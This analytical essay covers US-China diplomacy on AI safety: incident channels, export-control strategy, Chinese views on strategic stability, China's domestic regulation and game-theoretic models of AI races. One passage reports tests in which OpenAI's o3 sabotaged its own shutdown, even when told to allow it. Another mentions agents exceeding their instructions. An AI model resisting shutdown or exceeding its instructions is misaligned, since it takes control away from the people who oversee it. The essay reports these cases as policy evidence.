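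He thinks China is not ready to bargain in good faith. He estimated that Chinese AI was eight months behind, close enough for Beijing to hope to catch up. He believes Chinese officials want talks mainly to obtain American technology, and he adds that Chinese military strategists see arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages. Chinese leaders also haven't lived through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, after which Washington and Moscow signed their hotline agreement and a limited nuclear test ban within about nine months.

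McGuire considers three ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could loosen export controls, let China catch up and hope it behaved well. It could wait for an AI disaster bad enough to frighten Chinese leaders. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing the gaps in its chip controls, which he thinks would widen the lead to 18 or 24 months. He favors the last option because he thinks China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on Chinese AI in return for modest limits on American capabilities. He expects China to comply because the United States could use its better models to catch and punish cheating.

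In the meantime, McGuire would accept a regular dialogue on shared dangers, such as a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon, but he would refuse to discuss export controls in it. He does not want an agreement yet. A disaster might change his mind about the timing, though he considers it reckless to wait for one.

The plan would take a long time. If Chinese developers had made no further progress after May 2026, the American lead would have taken 16 months to grow from eight months to 24. If they advanced at half the American speed, it would take 32 months, until January 2029. McGuire also writes that models double in capability every four months, so American models would double eight times in those 32 months, with no agreement between the two countries covering them.

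He thought nuclear weapons were probably the only military field in which both countries would willingly give up the benefits of AI. That may already look too pessimistic, because the understanding Bessent described after Shenzhen covers all major military operations. But Beijing has not clearly confirmed the understanding, so it is weak evidence against his prediction.

### Compete and talk at the same time

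Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, also worked to keep the American lead. But in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he does not want to widen it before negotiating. He argues that diplomacy is essential because the competition is so intense. Armed forces that use AI will have less time to decide, and an automated system could start a conflict that neither government wanted. He therefore proposes sustained talks between senior officials, even if they are modest at first.

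According to Sullivan, the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials distrusted American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. He takes the result as proof that the two countries can manage a danger while competing. But the negotiations took that long even though neither side gave up anything it was known to want. An agreement that required such a concession would presumably take longer, which is a reason to start early and to expect little soon.

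Sullivan doubts that nuclear arms control is a good model for AI. The same AI system can speed up medical research and help someone build a weapon, and experts disagree about how far the technology will advance. He does not reject limits in principle, but he proposes none on American development and sets no condition for ending the talks.

Bessent puts more weight on winning. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Less than two weeks after Gonzalez's report, he proposed the incident alert system to He Lifeng in New York.

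Bessent sees no contradiction between protecting the American lead and discussing guardrails with China. During the Beijing summit he said that China wanted the discussions because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be talks if China were ahead. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, also quotes him as wanting to apply "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world". He would accept warnings about incidents and an exchange of testing methods, but would refuse anything that stifled American innovation. Stanciuc reported that he kept chip controls out of the alert proposal.

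The think tank ORF Middle East objects in *Chips Without Architecture* that this makes cooperation "an instrument of competitive position rather than a safety obligation". The objection matters most if the lead shrinks. An accident would be just as dangerous, but by Bessent's reasoning Beijing would have less interest in talking about it.

Trump has been less consistent. After the Beijing summit he said the two countries could work together on guardrails. By 13 September he was arguing that winning would help with the risks, because "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes Trump as saying during Xi's visit to Washington that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

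The White House announced the AI dialogue late on 25 September. The next day Trump told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). He has also said that governing AI with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

His remarks and Bessent's policy can be reconciled, because a government can exchange warnings without sharing technology or restraining its companies. Chinese negotiators may still wonder how much Bessent can agree to. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, noted the same split while Xi was in Washington.

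### Talks as a trap

Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, a Washington think tank, and the physicist Michael Hochberg make the most complete case against an agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026). They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and because it is behind, so it gains if everyone else slows down. They say American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Dodge and Hochberg therefore want the United States to deny China technology and move "as quickly as possible".

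Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, answered a question about how to approach AI talks with China by talking about chips. He compared AI to the F-35 fighter, which he said the United States does not sell to China "because we want to be ahead". The Star's *US House foreign affairs chair warns AI sales to China could make* (2026) also quotes him as calling each chip sold to China "a little Chinese hacker". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property. In the same article, Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, were open to a dialogue.

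The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomes talks but worries that finance officials who need something to announce at a summit will agree to binding limits on a technology they do not understand. As examples of how binding limits can fail, its *AI Dialogue with China* cites the naval treaty of 1922, which Japan abandoned after other navies had planned their fleets around it, and the biological weapons ban of 1972, which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

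The table compares these positions. Only Banks has set out an explicit test, so the rest of the last column is inferred from the others' objections.

| Who | Would accept | Would refuse | What might change their mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Hochberg | Nothing that depends on Chinese cooperation | Any arms control for AI | A change in China's political system or aims |
| Mast | No form of talks that he has described | Sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools | Unclear |
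| Blumenthal | Nothing for now | A channel that exposes American technology | Good reason to trust Beijing |
| R Street Institute | Regular talks, crisis channels and voluntary norms | Enforceable limits | A reliable way to detect cheating |
| Banks | Talks on steps that America should take anyway | A "grand bargain" or arms control | A limit worth keeping even if China cheated |

In TSPR's *A look at Trump's goals for his summit in China* (2026), John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said that trust has to come from measuring how well China kept its earlier agreements. The incident channel could be a small test of this kind and help win over sceptics, since American officials would learn whether their Chinese counterparts answered calls and sent accurate notices.

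The risk that China will learn American secrets also depends on what the talks cover, since a notice about a break-in need not describe how the model works. American officials may learn something too, as the former officials in Chow's report hoped.

Banks's test allows a good deal of cooperation. He would discuss a policy with China only if the United States ought to adopt it alone, knowing that China might cheat. Protecting model weights from theft and keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons both pass easily. A cap on training runs fails if the United States would be worse off as the only country observing it.

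In practice, the Office of Senator Jim Banks has published something close to Sheehan's proposal for parallel safety work, although Banks starts from distrust. Banks's test protects well against a bad bargain, but it also excludes the restraints that require a bargain, because each country would accept them only if the other did. If rivalry is making both countries careless, the test gives them no way to agree to stop.

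### Whether a lead buys caution

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is good evidence that a leading company can use its lead to be careful. After announcing the model in April 2026, Anthropic waited nine weeks before releasing Fable 5, a public version that blocks sensitive questions about hacking and biology, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. A company with a Chinese rival close behind might have felt unable to wait that long. But nine weeks is only about a quarter of the lead that McGuire estimated, and a company can delay releasing one model without slowing its work on the next.

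The government has been less willing to give up some of the lead to proceed more carefully. When leading AI executives called for a slower pace in September, Trump said that they wanted to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". He believed that the lead was large and gave it as a reason not to slow down, so a lead does not automatically make a government more cautious.

A lead cannot serve every purpose its supporters have for it. If the United States were 24 months ahead and spent six of them on safety, it would have 18 left to bargain with. A negotiator who wants as much leverage as possible will advise against spending any. People who believe in Banks's threshold will give the same advice, at least until America has crossed it. By then it may be too late for some precautions, because the models would already be improving themselves.

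Supporters of export controls reply, fairly, that Washington can widen the gap by slowing China without asking American developers to go faster, and that the developers can use the extra months for testing. But as Sullivan points out, American AI companies also compete with one another. A two-year lead over China would not let OpenAI slow down if Anthropic were only two months behind. The companies would spend the extra time on safety only if a law or an agreement required it of all the leading ones, which is roughly what Amodei's proposed legislation would do.

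Dodge and Hochberg would not spend the time at all. Their article, in a part they say the AI model Claude largely wrote, describes tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. It still did so in seven when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg still recommend maximum speed and do not explain how developers would solve such problems at that pace.

### Why Beijing might not wait

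McGuire expects China to have "little leverage" once the American lead is wide. If the Chinese government heard this plan, it would have strong reason to buy or copy what it could now, and to avoid serious negotiations until it had closed the gap. McGuire's own evidence suggests it would respond this way. He says that fear of falling further behind already drives Chinese AI policy, and he reports that Chinese strategists blame Soviet concessions in arms talks for weakening the Soviet Union. They are therefore unlikely to want to make concessions from a weak position themselves.

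The pressure from export controls could also weaken over time. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, argues that the controls only speed up China's effort to make its own chips, because Beijing prefers a temporary gap to permanent dependence on American suppliers. If he is right, Washington would have less to offer or withhold by the time it was ready to negotiate.

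McGuire answers that Beijing's willingness to wait does not matter if it cannot catch up. He puts China's 2026 output of AI computing power at about 2 percent of American firms' output, and he thinks Chinese companies are already smuggling and copying as much as they can. The threat of a wider gap might therefore change their behaviour very little.

That may hold for a few years, but Beijing would still have to believe that a stronger United States would accept limits on itself. Bessent expects that China would not talk if it were ahead, and Trump thinks the country in the lead should not open up. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the United States would offer them nothing if it were two years ahead.

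A column on the conservative site Townhall (2026) avoids this difficulty by proposing to use the lead now. It argues that the Geneva talks failed "because there was no leverage. There is now", and recommends minimum guardrails against weaponised and runaway AI. The lead probably helped bring China to talks in 2026, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since China had already come to Geneva and, by McGuire's account, had long wanted a dialogue.

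Washington could make McGuire's plan more attractive to Beijing by saying now which limits it would accept on American companies and how large a lead it wants first. McGuire mentions only "modest constraints". American negotiators would struggle to promise even those as long as Trump refuses to slow AI development at all.

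## The case made in China for stability between equals

McGuire would wait to negotiate until China was far enough behind to be afraid. Chinese officials reject talks on those terms. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two presidents agreed to build a "constructive" relationship of strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Foreign Minister Wang Yi then explained that, for China, fairness includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage". McGuire recommends that the United States seek roughly that kind of advantage.

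Nearly all Chinese officials and scholars repeat the formula, but they disagree about how far to accept competition and whether crisis lines are worth having while the larger dispute continues.

### What the formula asks of Washington

Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports Wang's definitions of respect, fairness and reciprocity. Respect covers each country's territory, political system and "core interests". Fairness means settling differences by consultation and giving up zero-sum contests. Reciprocity means that neither country stands above the other or bullies it. On AI, Wang said the two countries should use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other".

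In May, according to Liu's comparison of the two governments' accounts, the White House mentioned only fairness and reciprocity, words American officials usually use about tariffs and market access. The September formula added "respect", which for Beijing includes Taiwan. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi calls Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries and warns of "clashes and even conflicts" if Washington mishandles it. Liu points out that the White House fact sheet in May didn't mention Taiwan.

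The Chinese formula makes stability depend on the disputes between the two countries, while the American idea of a floor under the relationship is supposed to hold regardless of them. In May, Xi described four kinds of stability: cooperation as the mainstay, competition within proper limits, manageable differences and lasting peace. A hotline helps to manage differences and keep the peace, but does almost nothing to make cooperation the mainstay.

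In an interview translated in *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*, an article in the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, Shen Yi of Fudan University in Shanghai says that strategic stability during the Cold War required no trust, only ways to keep a crisis from getting out of hand. He wants the US-China version to cover trade, technology and supply chains as well, and considers merely "avoiding war" a low level of stability. By this definition, a new restriction on chips is destabilising even if neither side makes a military move.

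A commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, compares healthy competition to athletics and the unhealthy kind to boxing. It also objects to winning by tying the other side's hands and feet, which readers in Beijing and Washington would take as a reference to export controls.

A definition this broad makes it easy to accuse the other side of a breach. Rush Doshi, a China specialist quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, expects Beijing to say that American measures to counter Chinese overproduction or deter a war violate the new framework. The breadth also makes the definition a poor guide in an emergency. A duty officer who sees a stray drone on the radar needs to know whom to call, and can't learn that from "competition within proper limits".

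The difference showed at a dinner in New York in November, where Bessent set out his agenda for the AI talks and China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke. Xie repeated the September formula and called for cooperation to be the main theme of the relationship, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026).

### How Chinese scholars differ about competition

Diao Daming of Renmin University argues in the People's Daily that strategic competition is the wrong starting point for policy because it rests on a misreading of China's development and solves neither country's problems. Shen, more resigned, accepts that competition has become normal and asks for boundaries and rules.

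Wu Xinbo, a colleague of Shen's at Fudan University, calls Cold War stability negative because it rested on each side's fear of destruction. In a Fudan article, he hopes the new label will "dilute the narrative of competition". But he also told an interviewer that it "wins time and space for our development". That remark strongly supports the suspicion among some Americans that Beijing wants a quiet period in which to catch up, though supporters of an American lead want time for much the same purpose.

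Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University and Zhang Xueyu of Peking University are closer to the American idea of a floor. In *Building a Relationship Based on Strategic Stability* (2026), they argue that the concept of strategic stability will take hold if meetings between leaders produce better communication, better crisis management and practical results.

Some outsiders think Beijing's expectations are lower than its language suggests. Nye, in *Beijing Redefines Stability as Non-Interference*, compares the phrase with Chinese labels for the relationship going back to the "constructive strategic partnership" of 1997. The 2026 label is the first that doesn't lead with partnership or cooperation, so Nye reads it as a downgrade. This reading fits Wu's remark about time better than it fits Wang's talk of cooperation.

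### The objection to guardrails

The Chinese objection to guardrails is older than the formula. Qin Gang gave the best-known version on 7 March 2023, at his first press conference as foreign minister, a month after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. He said that by guardrails Washington meant China should not respond when struck or insulted. He added that no guardrail could stop the relationship from derailing if the United States did not brake.

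Chinese officers and scholars have applied similar reasoning, and often the same seatbelt comparison, to hotlines and rules for encounters at sea. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, and the danger of a collision is one reason for them to keep some distance. If a hotline and agreed manoeuvres make each patrol safer, Washington can send more patrols, and send them closer. China runs few patrols near the American coast, so it would gain little freedom in return.

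Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, was asked in Singapore in June 2023 how to prevent dangerous encounters. He replied that foreign warships and military aircraft should stay away from waters and airspace near China, and advised other countries to "mind your own business".

RAND used the same reasoning in its seatbelt warning about nuclear locks for Pakistan. It would be inconsistent to take that reasoning seriously when an American think tank applies it to Chinese weapons but dismiss it when a Chinese minister applies it to American patrols.

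Still, the evidence for the Chinese version is weak. China broke off several military dialogues in August 2022, but the patrols continued. The day before Li spoke, a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. The lack of a working channel deterred American captains little, if at all. The argument also leaves out the Chinese captains and pilots who choose how close to come.

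The objection has not kept Beijing from making agreements either. China agreed with the United States on rules for air and sea encounters in 2014. In September 2026 it accepted the AI incident channel and, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), agreed to conclude the military memorandum "as soon as possible". These agreements don't guarantee that China will respond in a crisis, and it has left hotline calls unanswered in past ones. But Beijing now seems to treat the objection more as a reason to keep such arrangements narrow than to refuse them.

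It also applies to some AI proposals much more than to others. A civilian incident line should create little temptation, because a company is unlikely to supervise its agents less carefully just because a diplomat could explain the damage afterwards. An agreement on how uncrewed boats behave near each other is different, because it would presuppose that American boats will operate near China. Beijing will probably be slower to accept the incidents agreement that Horowitz and Scharre want than the civilian line that IAPS designed.

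### What Xiao and Cai would accept

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's security studies centre CISS, would start with small steps. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao objects to describing AI as a race, arguing that this obscures how much the two countries' researchers and suppliers depend on one another. The description also rewards speed, which makes openness about risks politically awkward, and leads officials to see even the other side's precautions as hostile moves.

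Xiao's main fear, which also motivates American advocates of crisis channels, is that a failure "may be perceived as intent". Xiao therefore wants exchanges on how to test models, exercises that simulate system failures, talks on terminology and a way to communicate about incidents, "especially where attribution is uncertain". The last measure would cover accidents that look like attacks, a gap in the IAPS design.

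Xiao also takes a more favourable lesson from the Cold War than Wu, who sees a stability built on terror. Xiao sees two hostile governments that still set up hotlines and agreed on arms control. For Xiao, the two countries can keep competing over what AI can do as long as they manage its dangers separately from that competition. Shen's definition of strategic stability includes technology restrictions, which makes that separation difficult.

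Cai Cuihong of Fudan sets more conditions. *Shared safety responsibility* (Cai, 2026), published in China Daily on the first day of the Beijing summit, starts from the claim that the two countries have different strengths. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese institutions produced 35, according to Stanford University figures Cai cites. China led in research papers, citations and patents, and Cai considers it strong at applying AI cheaply in industry. Cai argues that a country with its own strengths will not let Washington write the rules alone.

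Cai would rest guardrails on three principles:

- Reciprocity: the two countries exchange methods for classifying risks, testing models and reporting incidents, and neither inspects the other against standards it wrote itself.
- Boundaries: they discuss cyberattacks, loss of control, critical infrastructure and AI in nuclear command, but do not use safety as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.
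- Openness: the United Nations, standards bodies and developing countries take part.

The first principle affects nearly every proposal so far. Cai would not treat one country's test results as an international standard, and that presumably includes the American government's tests of DeepSeek's model. Cai also rules out "intrusive audits of model weights, training data or core engineering parameters".

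That would rule out a perplexity limit if inspectors had to run the model themselves, and probably any replay of a training run outside a sealed computer. Counting chips and watching large data centres from outside would still be possible. American companies would be just as reluctant to open their models to Chinese inspectors, so the condition is less of an obstacle than it sounds and mostly narrows the choice of method.

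### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi rarely speaks at length about AI in public, but he did so at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in an address published as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026). He asked "how to get along with thinking machines" and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". In the next sentence he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above others'.

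Beijing uses "overstretching" to describe American restrictions on chips and technology. Xi thus argued for safety and against such restrictions in the same passage, as parts of one idea of security. An American official may think Xi was making cooperation on safety conditional on easing the restrictions, though he did not say so.

It is less clear what Xi meant by control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, notes that the Chinese word for "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The speech is the first she knows of in which Xi applied the phrase "loss of control" specifically to AI. But she does not think it shows that China's leaders worry about *alignment*, the problem of making a model pursue the aims its developers intend.

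Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a small but real shift in how Chinese leaders treat AI safety. When Chinese models were well behind, she writes, officials regulated applications and treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern. Now that the models are near the frontier, Xi gives safety a prominent place. She leaves open whether he does this out of conviction or to gain international credibility. Either motive could produce useful rules, but a government seeking credibility would care more about tests it can announce than about those its own models might fail.

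### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The speech also celebrated the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States has not joined. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation was not yet fully operating.

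WAICO's main functions are harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI, according to the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. None of these measures would limit a dangerous model or warn other countries about one.

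WAICO matters to Washington mainly for political reasons. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes it in the DigiChina collection as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to spread Chinese technology. She expects it to appeal to countries that cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules they did not help write, but she wants to see broader membership before calling it a success. Johanna Costigan of DigiChina doubts that Beijing would practice the diversity it talks about. She finds it hard to imagine China supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model in traditional characters and local languages.

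A large organisation of this kind is of little immediate use for talks between two governments. But it gives Beijing somewhere else to take its proposals if Washington refuses them, and Trump's opposition to global rules makes a refusal more likely.

### What China regulates at home

Sheehan thinks China's AI rules are the most extensive and detailed in the world and have not dramatically slowed innovation. Regulators built them over about four years, starting with the control of information online. The table lists the main parts.

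| Measure | What it does | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and testing | Developers register public AI services and test them before launch | Banned or harmful content |
| Labelling | Providers and platforms mark AI-generated text, images, sound and video | Deception, fraud and rumour |
| Companion chatbots | Providers must watch for dependence and distress | Harm to users, especially children |
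| Agents | Regulators are developing safeguards for systems that act on their own | Unauthorised actions, and possibly loss of control |
| National emergency plan, 2025 | Lists AI security incidents among the emergencies that officials prepare for | Potentially catastrophe, but only once something has happened |

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a standard that lists 31 risks for developers to check. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values". A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. The standard mentions biological weapons and models that copy themselves as longer-term concerns, but the required tests are about content.

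A December 2025 draft of the companion rules would have required providers to have a person take over a conversation when a user threatened suicide, and to remind users to take a break after two hours. These measures address a real danger to individuals, but they would not stop anyone from making a pathogen.

Rules on agents could matter more for catastrophic risk, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is the most likely source of an accident like the Medicare breach. These rules are also the least settled. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard speakers at the Shanghai conference ask whether agents should have legal liability and which technical standards should apply when agents from different countries interact.

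Most of China's detailed rules address information and consumer protection, and the measures that might address catastrophe are newer and vaguer. But a regulator that already examines models before release could add a test for hacking ability or help with weapons far more easily than one starting from nothing. Schaefer expects something like this, with more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. In July, Lu still described China's requirements for the underlying models as modest.

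### Safety talks as a route to chips

Many Americans suspect that Beijing joins safety talks to get export controls lifted. McGuire believes this, and Knight and Singer's account of the Geneva talks supports it. Xi's pairing of human control with "overstretching" and Wang's definition of fairness also suggest this.

The events of autumn 2026 count against the strong form of the suspicion. China accepted the AI dialogue and the incident channel even though Washington had kept chip controls out of the proposal. The Chinese commentators who listed aims for November asked for definitions and a duty to report. Sheehan warns against trading safety for chips but cites no case of Beijing proposing this. Cai asks that safety not become a pretext for restrictions but does not make lifting them a condition for talks.

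Beijing seems to want both cooperation on AI safety and access to chips, and will probably bring up chips whenever it can. There is no public evidence that it has refused to work on safety until it gets chips, though officials may have set that condition in private. The evidence from November is unclear. Xi called for coordination on AI safety just after Washington moved to tighten chip access, but annoyance over chips is one possible reason for the silence about the session promised for that month.

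Washington also has weak grounds to complain that China mixes AI with other subjects, because both governments agreed to include the AI dialogue in a set of talks about tariffs.

### Two meanings of AI risk

The second American reply is that the two governments would be discussing different things, and China's regulatory record supports this. If someone used an American open-weight model to flood Chinese social media with forged speeches by party leaders, Beijing might well call that a serious AI security incident and expect help. American officials would see political speech, which they would have neither the wish nor the legal power to suppress.

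But the two lists of dangers overlap. An American official would recognise most of the dangers Cai names and those the Shanghai AI Lab tests for. Yuyuan Tantian's agenda for November began with shared definitions, so at least some people on the Chinese side want to solve the problem by agreeing on terms.

The channel could work if it covered a short list of events that both governments fear and each left its other concerns to its own regulators. Beijing would have to leave political content off the list, and Washington would have to accept that Chinese officials will keep treating it as a safety matter. Neither concession involves chips or Taiwan, but a Chinese official who takes the September formula literally might still refuse to make a concession while the dispute over either was going badly.

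## Does rivalry make AI less safe?

Supporters of mutual limits think the race makes developers careless, and supporters of an American lead think a wide enough lead would let developers be careful. Both assume that a developer tests less when a rival is close behind. That is plausible, but whether it happens depends on how much time the developer would save by cutting tests and how much it fears an accident.

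### A race between two countries

A simple game with invented numbers illustrates how the pressure works. Two countries are each about to build a much stronger AI system and must decide whether to test it fully or skip most of the tests. The country that leads gets 10 points and the one that trails gets 4. The chance of a catastrophe is 2 percent if the leader tested fully and 12 percent if it skipped most of the tests. In a catastrophe, both countries get −10 instead.

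Countries that make the same choice have equal chances of leading. A country that skips tests while its rival does not will lead 90 percent of the time. The average payoffs are:

- Both test: 0.98 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) + 0.02 × (−10) = 6.66.
- Skip alone: 0.9 × (0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 10) + 0.1 × (0.98 × 4 − 0.02 × 10) = 7.21.
- Test alone: 0.1 × (0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10) + 0.9 × (0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 10) = 3.05.
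- Both skip: 0.88 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4) + 0.12 × (−10) = 4.96.

Each country does better by skipping testing, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, a country gets 7.21 by skipping and 6.66 by testing. If the rival skips, it gets 4.96 by skipping and 3.05 by testing. So both skip and get 4.96, though each would get 6.66 if both tested. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*.

Now suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad, at −20. A country that skips testing while the other tests runs an 11 percent risk of catastrophe, so its payoff falls by 1.10. If both countries test, the risk is 2 percent, so each country's payoff falls by only 0.20.

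| This country | Its rival | Payoff if catastrophe is −10 | Payoff if catastrophe is −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Tests | 6.66 | 6.46 |
| Skips | Tests | 7.21 | 6.11 |
| Tests | Skips | 3.05 | 1.95 |
| Skips | Skips | 4.96 | 3.76 |

The second game is an *assurance game*, in which a country should test if it expects its rival to test, but should still skip testing if it expects the rival to skip. Two countries that both want to be careful may therefore end up racing because neither trusts the other. With these numbers, a country should test only if it is at least 84 percent sure that its rival will. If a catastrophe were as bad as −50, it would need to be only 33 percent sure.

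The two games require different agreements. In the assurance game, each country needs good evidence that the other is testing. Technical talks or outside evaluators might provide that evidence, and neither country would then have a reason to cheat.

In the prisoner's dilemma, evidence of this kind is not enough, because a country gains by skipping tests even when it is certain that its rival will run them. The agreement has to make cheating leave a country worse off. If the rival could discover the cheating in time and skip its own tests in response, the cheater would get 4.96 instead of 7.21, and a 25 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter it. In reality, the rival might discover the cheating too late to respond.

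A small change in how often a country leads when it alone skips can also turn one game into the other. At 75 percent, the first game would become an assurance game even with a catastrophe at −10. People who believe in Senator Banks's threshold, beyond which a lead becomes permanent, would value leading at far more than 10, which makes the dilemma worse.

### What the formal models find

The best-known model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team in the model chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that harms every team equally.

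*Enmity* measures how much a team minds losing. A team with enmity 0 does not care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is 2, greater capability can put a team ahead by as much as 2, while dropping every precaution adds only 1 to its score.

For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

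| Enmity | μ | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk falls when skill matters more than haste and when the teams are less hostile. Surprisingly, it is lowest when neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. When both teams' capabilities are public, even a strong team cuts safety if the other is close behind.

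Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the danger, but their formulas have exceptions. In the third row of the table, where enmity and μ are both low, two teams that know everything are safer than two teams that know only their own capabilities.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, think the exceptions are more common. They object to the assumption that the higher score always wins, because research involves luck. In their model the first side's chance of winning is:

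e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the two sides' scores and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. When m is 0, each side has an even chance of winning whatever it does. As m grows, the result approaches the older model, in which the slightest advantage is enough to win.

They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when the race is highly decisive. In less decisive races, a side that learns it is far behind competes less, and this benefit outweighs the danger of close rivals discovering how close they are. In their main example, which has high enmity, the threshold is m = 6. At that level, a side that gives up 0.1 of safety against an otherwise equal rival wins 65 percent of the time. In the game above, a side that makes the same sacrifice wins 90 percent of the time, so that race is very decisive.

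The models therefore give different results when hostile rivals learn each other's strength, but in both, the rivals are safest when neither knows even its own. No government can arrange that in AI, where companies publish their test scores and researchers rank the systems. The leading American and Chinese developers are also close in capability, so if this race is highly decisive, it resembles the most dangerous case in both models.

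It is uncertain whether the race is that decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology refines an existing one. This describes companies that improve their models by adding computing power, but it fits less well if the next advance depends on a new idea.

Their main historical example shows how secrecy can make a race worse. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. By 1965 the United States had built more than a thousand. The case shows the harm of overestimating a rival, but it concerns how many weapons were built, not how carefully.

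In the basic versions of both models, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's carelessness can cause one. These races are more dangerous, because each side bears the risks of the other's choices and gets less benefit from its own precautions. The AI race probably belongs in this group, since a model that is six months behind can still be used to hack a hospital's computers.

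A wider American lead would not necessarily make the race safer either. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a larger gap between rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A weaker rival that badly fears losing may use a risky technology before it has caught up. If this describes Beijing, Chris McGuire's plan for a lead of 18 or 24 months could push Chinese developers to take more risks while they were behind.

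These models are not evidence of what AI companies do, but they suggest that officials should choose carefully what information they exchange. Sheehan's proposed exchanges about testing would supply the information that helps in the assurance game, but news that a rival's next AI system is almost as strong as one's own could be harmful.

### Safeguards that rivalry has weakened

The most direct evidence comes from Trump, who called off the signing of an executive order on AI in late May 2026, a few hours before the ceremony. The order would have asked developers to submit new models to federal agencies for voluntary review up to 90 days before release. Dang and Quaggin, in *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China*, quote him as saying he did not want anything to "get in the way of that lead".

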